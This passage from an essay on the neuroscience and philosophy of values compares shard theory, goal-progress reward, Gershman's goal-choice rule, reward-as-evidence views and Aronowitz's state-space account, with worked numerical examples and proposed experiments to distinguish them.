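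AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, offered himself as a counterexample to Pope's claim that people's choice of food rarely depends on what sort of person they want to be. Filan is a vegan, and he rules out meat on a menu for that reason. Pope answered that Filan was unusual, and suggested that people learn to prefer moral beliefs that apply consistently. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if its defenders can add a new influence for every counterexample.

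A more serious criticism is that people also plan with explicit goals. Suppose someone bets a woman who hates spiders that she can't spend a night in a haunted house. If her hatred only influences her when she thinks of spiders, and she never pictures the house in detail, she will take the bet and spend the night among spiders. If she knows that she hates spiders, she can check any plan for them, even one unlike anything she has done before. People clearly do this at least some of the time. Pope could reply that reward taught her the habit of checking, but the check works because she has a general belief about what she dislikes.

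One critic, who spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, adds that people can learn what reward is. A baby can't aim at his reward signal because he doesn't know he has one, but an adult who has read about dopamine could make that signal her goal. Pope answers that the brain's internal scores shape behaviour but aren't what anyone cares about. He points out that people don't want brain surgery that would convince them everything was fine. Knowing about reward lets people pursue it but doesn't give them a motive to.

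The overview acknowledges that a circuit that strengthens whatever the brain was doing half a minute ago also can't explain why people get better with age at recognising which of their past decisions were mistakes. They sometimes recognise a mistake years later, without any new punishment.

### Progress towards a goal

A woman who regrets a decision she made ten years ago may be comparing the result with something she wanted to achieve. Juechems and Summerfield think that reward itself often comes from this kind of comparison. Their solution to the reward paradox is that the brain computes its own reward by measuring progress towards desired states. With the ordinary geometric measure of distance, their proposal is:

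distance = √[(θ₁ − θ₁\*)² + (θ₂ − θ₂\*)² + …]

reward = distance before − distance after

Here θ₁ is where the person stands on one dimension, such as professional status, and θ₁\* is where she wants to be. Suppose a student is 3 units short of the grades she wants and 4 units short of the social life she wants. Her distance is √(9 + 16), or 5. An evening with friends that closes one unit of the social gap reduces the distance to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. An evening of study that closes one unit of the grades gap reduces it to 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Once the social gap is down to 1, another evening with friends gives a reward of only 0.16, while an evening of study gives 0.93. The value of each activity depends on what she currently lacks most.

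This also makes long-term plans more manageable. A high-school student who tried to maximise reward would have to compare a huge number of possible futures. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that she instead decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that, such as getting into law school, doing well in her exams and perhaps staying in tonight.

To test the idea, Juechems and colleagues asked people to collect lions and elephants for a virtual zoo. Participants earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Their choices depended on how many animals were on offer and on which kind they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was higher when a choice did more to restore the balance, while activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex was higher when the imbalance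 was larger. This suggests that the brain can track how far a person is from a target. But the experimenters paid people for balance, so the study doesn't show that people set such targets for themselves or care about reaching them.

Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour doesn't fit their theory, such as animals drinking saccharin solution and people buying shoes on impulse. The diet cola drinker's enjoyment of sweetness would be another exception, although her wish to avoid calories fits the theory well.

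The main difficulty is explaining where the targets come from. A target for water can be inborn, but nobody is born wanting to be a lawyer. If the student learned to want this, something must have counted as success while she was learning. It can't have been progress towards becoming a lawyer, because she didn't have that goal yet. If it was progress towards an earlier goal, the same question arises about that goal. De Font-Reaulx presents this regress as a main objection to the view. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge the circularity and say they don't know how people arrive at goals. They suggest that complex goals might grow out of simple needs, or that people pick them up from friends and advertising. If every goal grows out of an inborn need, their view comes close to the view that values rest on innate reward. If friends supply the goals, they still have to explain why the student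 adopted this one and ignored the others.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule for choosing goals. An agent should pick the goal that it expects to go better than it currently predicts:

U = V − V̂

V is the reward the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its present estimate of that reward. U is the sum of the prediction errors along the way, with later errors counting for less. Each error includes the change in the estimate from one step to the next, so over the whole pursuit these changes cancel, leaving the total reward minus the estimate at the start. A climber choosing between three routes might face these numbers:

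| Route | Actual value, V | Estimate, V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One she has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One slightly beyond her | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One that is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She would choose the route slightly too hard for her and lose interest once she could climb it reliably. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred tasks they were getting better at. He also describes one in which most four- and five-year-olds took an easy-to-reach pencil from a wall when an adult told them to fetch one, but tended to go for pencils they had to jump for when the adult suggested making a game of it. His adult example is Bruce Masters, who holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs.

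Gershman's rule stops the regress, but only by putting one permanent aim above all the others. That aim, a preference for pleasant surprises, would have to be inborn, or someone would have to explain how people learned it. The climber also needs a way to tell which of her estimates are too low. If she knew exactly, she would already have corrected them, so she must rely on a rougher sign, such as how quickly she has been improving.

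The rule fits hobbies better than it fits loyalties. A mother who knows exactly how much she enjoys her children's company would have a U of 0 for spending time with them. Gershman allows for this with a mixed version, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3 and she correctly expects a value of 10, time with her children counts as 3 instead of 0. That is still less than 10, yet people don't usually care less about their children as they get to know them better. Gershman reports no new experiments, and he leaves open whether dopamine has any part in choosing goals.

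### Reward as evidence

People also discover that they never really wanted something they worked for. A new lawyer may say that she thought she wanted the career, but it was really her parents' idea. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study AI alignment, take such remarks fairly literally. The lawyer seems to have had a belief about her own values and found out that it was false. In 2024 they proposed that people learn about their values from reward signals, much as they learn about other facts from evidence.

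Their example is a man who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, without knowing what they are. He enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae. He imagines them squirming in his mouth, feels disgusted and lowers his opinion. Next he hears that they are very healthy. This gives him no particular feeling, but he already values health, so his opinion improves again. Finally he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, whether or not eating it conflicted with anything he cared about, so he decides that the disgust is weak evidence and partly ignores it.

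Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose he begins by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that eating the larvae is against his values. If he would feel disgust 90 per cent of the time when something was against his values and only 10 per cent of the time otherwise, the disgust should raise his estimate to 69 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

But if insects would disgust him 80 per cent of the time anyway, the 0.1 becomes 0.8 and the result is only 22 per cent. The feeling is just as strong in both cases, but he learns much less from it in the second. Under shard theory, it is harder to see why knowing the cause of a feeling should weaken its effect on him.

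De Font-Reaulx gives a more formal version of this idea. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the same number it tries to maximise, but he separates these two roles. In his model, a parameter θ, which the agent can't observe, determines each outcome's basic value, meaning how good it really is for the agent. The agent treats each reward signal as evidence about θ. Posting online as paul dfr, he describes the standard model as the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. He adds that an agent that doubts its signal has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later learn that it was wrong about what was valuable.

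The brain wouldn't need to do any explicit statistics for this to work. It could put the signal into the ordinary temporal-difference equation in place of reward, and under standard assumptions its estimates would still end up correct if the signal was right on average:

E[signal | what happened] = basic value of what happened

Suppose θ makes healthy eating good, so that lentils have a basic value of 0.8 and cake 0.3. If the signal is too high after some meals and too low after others, the errors cancel over many meals, and the agent's estimates settle around 0.8 and 0.3. Now suppose the signal responds to sugar instead, and gives 0.1 for lentils and 1 for cake. More meals will only make the agent surer that cake is better. De Font-Reaulx himself uses sugar and healthy eating as an example of how learning can fail.

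A person can correct this error if she has other evidence. In another of his examples, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. The label only helps because she already believes that so many calories are bad for her. She can't have learned that from a signal that rewards sugar, so she must have learned it some other way, such as by feeling unwell after eating too much. In mice, signals from the gut provide this kind of check on taste. If all of a person's signals were wrong in the same direction, nothing in her experience would reveal the error.

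De Font-Reaulx also compares direct stimulation of the reward system to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it. This explains why someone might refuse an electrode, but not what happens to people who have one. Portenoy's patient knew where her sensations came from, and they still controlled her behaviour for much of the time. The signal must be able to change what people want without their first judging whether it is reliable. De Font-Reaulx can allow for this, since he thinks reward signals act before reflection, but then knowing that a signal is false gives people only limited protection from it.

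### What is the evidence evidence of?

Light reaching the eye is evidence about a tree that would be there even if nobody looked, but it is less obvious what a reward signal could be evidence about. De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is whatever quantity the mind uses to set the strength of its motivation. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. A psychologist could explain everything Kurt does by saying that Kurt estimates how holy each action is, even if holiness doesn't exist.

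This is enough to explain Kurt's behaviour, but the mathematics also requires θ to have a true value, because otherwise the agent's estimates could not be correct. In the cake example, the signal misleads the agent because θ stands for healthy eating. If θ stood for sugar, the same signal would be accurate. Something has to determine which of these θ stands for in a particular person, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes that person's estimates accurate.

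*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up essay, attempts an answer by comparing values to an object in a computer-generated video. The object does not exist, but viewers can still learn about it, for instance by noticing a scratch they had missed. Assuming that the video shows a single object is also the simplest way to describe and predict what appears on the screen. Wentworth and Lorell think that a person's values are, similarly, the consistent pattern that best summarises her reward signals, if such a pattern exists.

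This lets them distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. If a woman's reward signals are different for years after she has a baby, the simplest description is that her values have changed. If she has always thought she wanted power, and then finds she can't bear to hurt people to get it, she may realise she would have felt the same at any earlier time. In that case her values were the same all along and she was wrong about them. On their account, a drug rush is like half of a television screen suddenly turning blue. The viewer concludes that the television is faulty, not that the object it shows has changed.

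Readers of the essay questioned whether the brain's faults are this easy to recognise. Some people who take a drug call it wonderful and don't regard the rush as a fault. One reader argued that a person blames the drug when she dislikes the idea of herself taking it, and otherwise accepts the feeling as her own. If so, she has to use her values to decide which signals to trust, although the signals were supposed to be evidence of her values. The same reader gave the example of someone whose allergy pill makes her sleepy. At first she blames the pill, but eventually she gives up on her work and wants to go to bed.

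Another reader brought up the salt-starved rats, which found salt disgusting until their bodies ran short of it. The rats' values might have changed, or they might have valued a healthy balance of salt the whole time. Under Wentworth and Lorell's approach, the better description is the one that better summarises the rewards. A complete record of someone's reward signals would then reveal much about her values, so the theory is closer than it first appears to the idea that an observer could read values from the reward system. The observer would still have to decide which signals were faulty. After ten years of addiction, the simplest summary of a person's reward signals might well be that she values the drug, even if she has spent those years trying to stop.

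### Values in the way a person divides up her options

These theories all assume a person already has options in mind. Aronowitz argues that values can also affect which options that person considers. Masha, the atheist who still plans lunch as a choice between meat and dairy, might eat something different if she asked herself whether she wanted spicy food. In reinforcement learning, the way an agent divides up situations and actions is its state space. Rewards and estimates attach to the options in that space, so a distinction missing from it can't affect the decision.

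Another of her characters, Hamza, cares about birds and always picks the option that is best for them. When he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double panes. If double-pane windows kill 6 birds a year on average and single-pane windows kill 7, he buys double. Visibly coated windows might kill only 1, and he knows that coating matters, but he never thinks to compare coated windows with uncoated ones. On the usual view, Hamza fully values birds and has made a planning mistake. Aronowitz thinks he is ambivalent about birds if he regularly overlooks distinctions that matter to them.

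One reply is that the division only reflects values that exist elsewhere. Aronowitz illustrates this with robots in a hedge maze. A robot that trims hedges has to represent their height, while one that finds its way out needs only a floor plan. An engineer can choose the best representation by subtracting the value of the resources it uses from the value of its results. If a floor plan leads to results worth 8 and uses resources worth 1, and a three-dimensional model leads to results worth 9 but uses resources worth 4, the floor plan is better, by 7 to 5. Someone who saw only the floor plan could guess the robot's job, but the job was set first and the floor plan adds nothing to it.

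Aronowitz replies that people don't choose their divisions in this way. Some come from upbringing or language, and these can remain after a person's aims change, partly because reorganising her memory every time would take a lot of effort. She cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when something changed direction, which is also when French tends to require a new verb.

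This shows that a person's current aims don't fully determine how she divides up the world, but it also creates a problem for the theory. Nobody would conclude that French speakers value changes of direction, so Aronowitz needs a way to tell divisions that express values from those that are only habits of language. Masha's history helps, because her division came from something she once sincerely valued. Masha would now disown the division, but Aronowitz thinks Masha could reasonably resolve the conflict either way. Aronowitz also says she found no study of whether people's past values survive in how they divide up their options.

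### What would tell these theories apart?

Researchers could test shard theory by praising people for honesty in one room and for generosity in another. Later, they would give people a choice between being honest and being generous in each room, with the same facts and consequences. If people's choices depended on the room, even after a reminder of what they had said mattered most to them, that would favour shard theory. On the goal-based view, people with the same goals who are equally far from reaching them should choose the same way in both rooms. If reward is evidence, the room should matter only if people take it as evidence of what is valuable.

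The goal-based view predicts that the reward signal will track progress towards whatever goal a person currently has. Researchers could test this by giving people a new, arbitrary target and reversing it halfway through without further training. If dopamine neurons immediately began to respond to progress towards the reversed target as they do to juice, the result would be hard to explain with the other theories. De Font-Reaulx expects reward signals to be simple and inborn, and shard theory predicts that new influences develop through repeated reward. The experiments on goals as rewards give some support to the goal-based prediction, but they measured choices, not dopamine. Even a positive result would concern goals that people adopt for an hour, which may not work like values.

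To test whether people treat reward as evidence, researchers could secretly give them a drug that makes any food more enjoyable, let them try a new dish, and then tell half of them about the drug. Later servings would also come with the drug, and everyone would know that they would be just as enjoyable. Someone who cares only about the enjoyment would have no reason to value the dish less after learning about the drug. If the people who were told did value it less, and the drop was larger when the drug explained more of their enjoyment, they would be treating the pleasure as evidence about something else. A general dislike of being drugged could produce a similar drop, so the researchers would also need a group who knew they had taken a drug with no effect on taste.

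Researchers could test Aronowitz's proposal by comparing people like Masha, former believers who once kept the dietary law, with people who learned the same categories without believing in them, for instance by cooking in a kosher kitchen. Both groups would have to rate every food the same and express the same secular views. If only the former believers still planned meals around meat and dairy, and were willing to give up a dish they preferred to keep the two apart, their old values would have survived in how they divided up their options. If the other group did the same, the division would look more like a habit.
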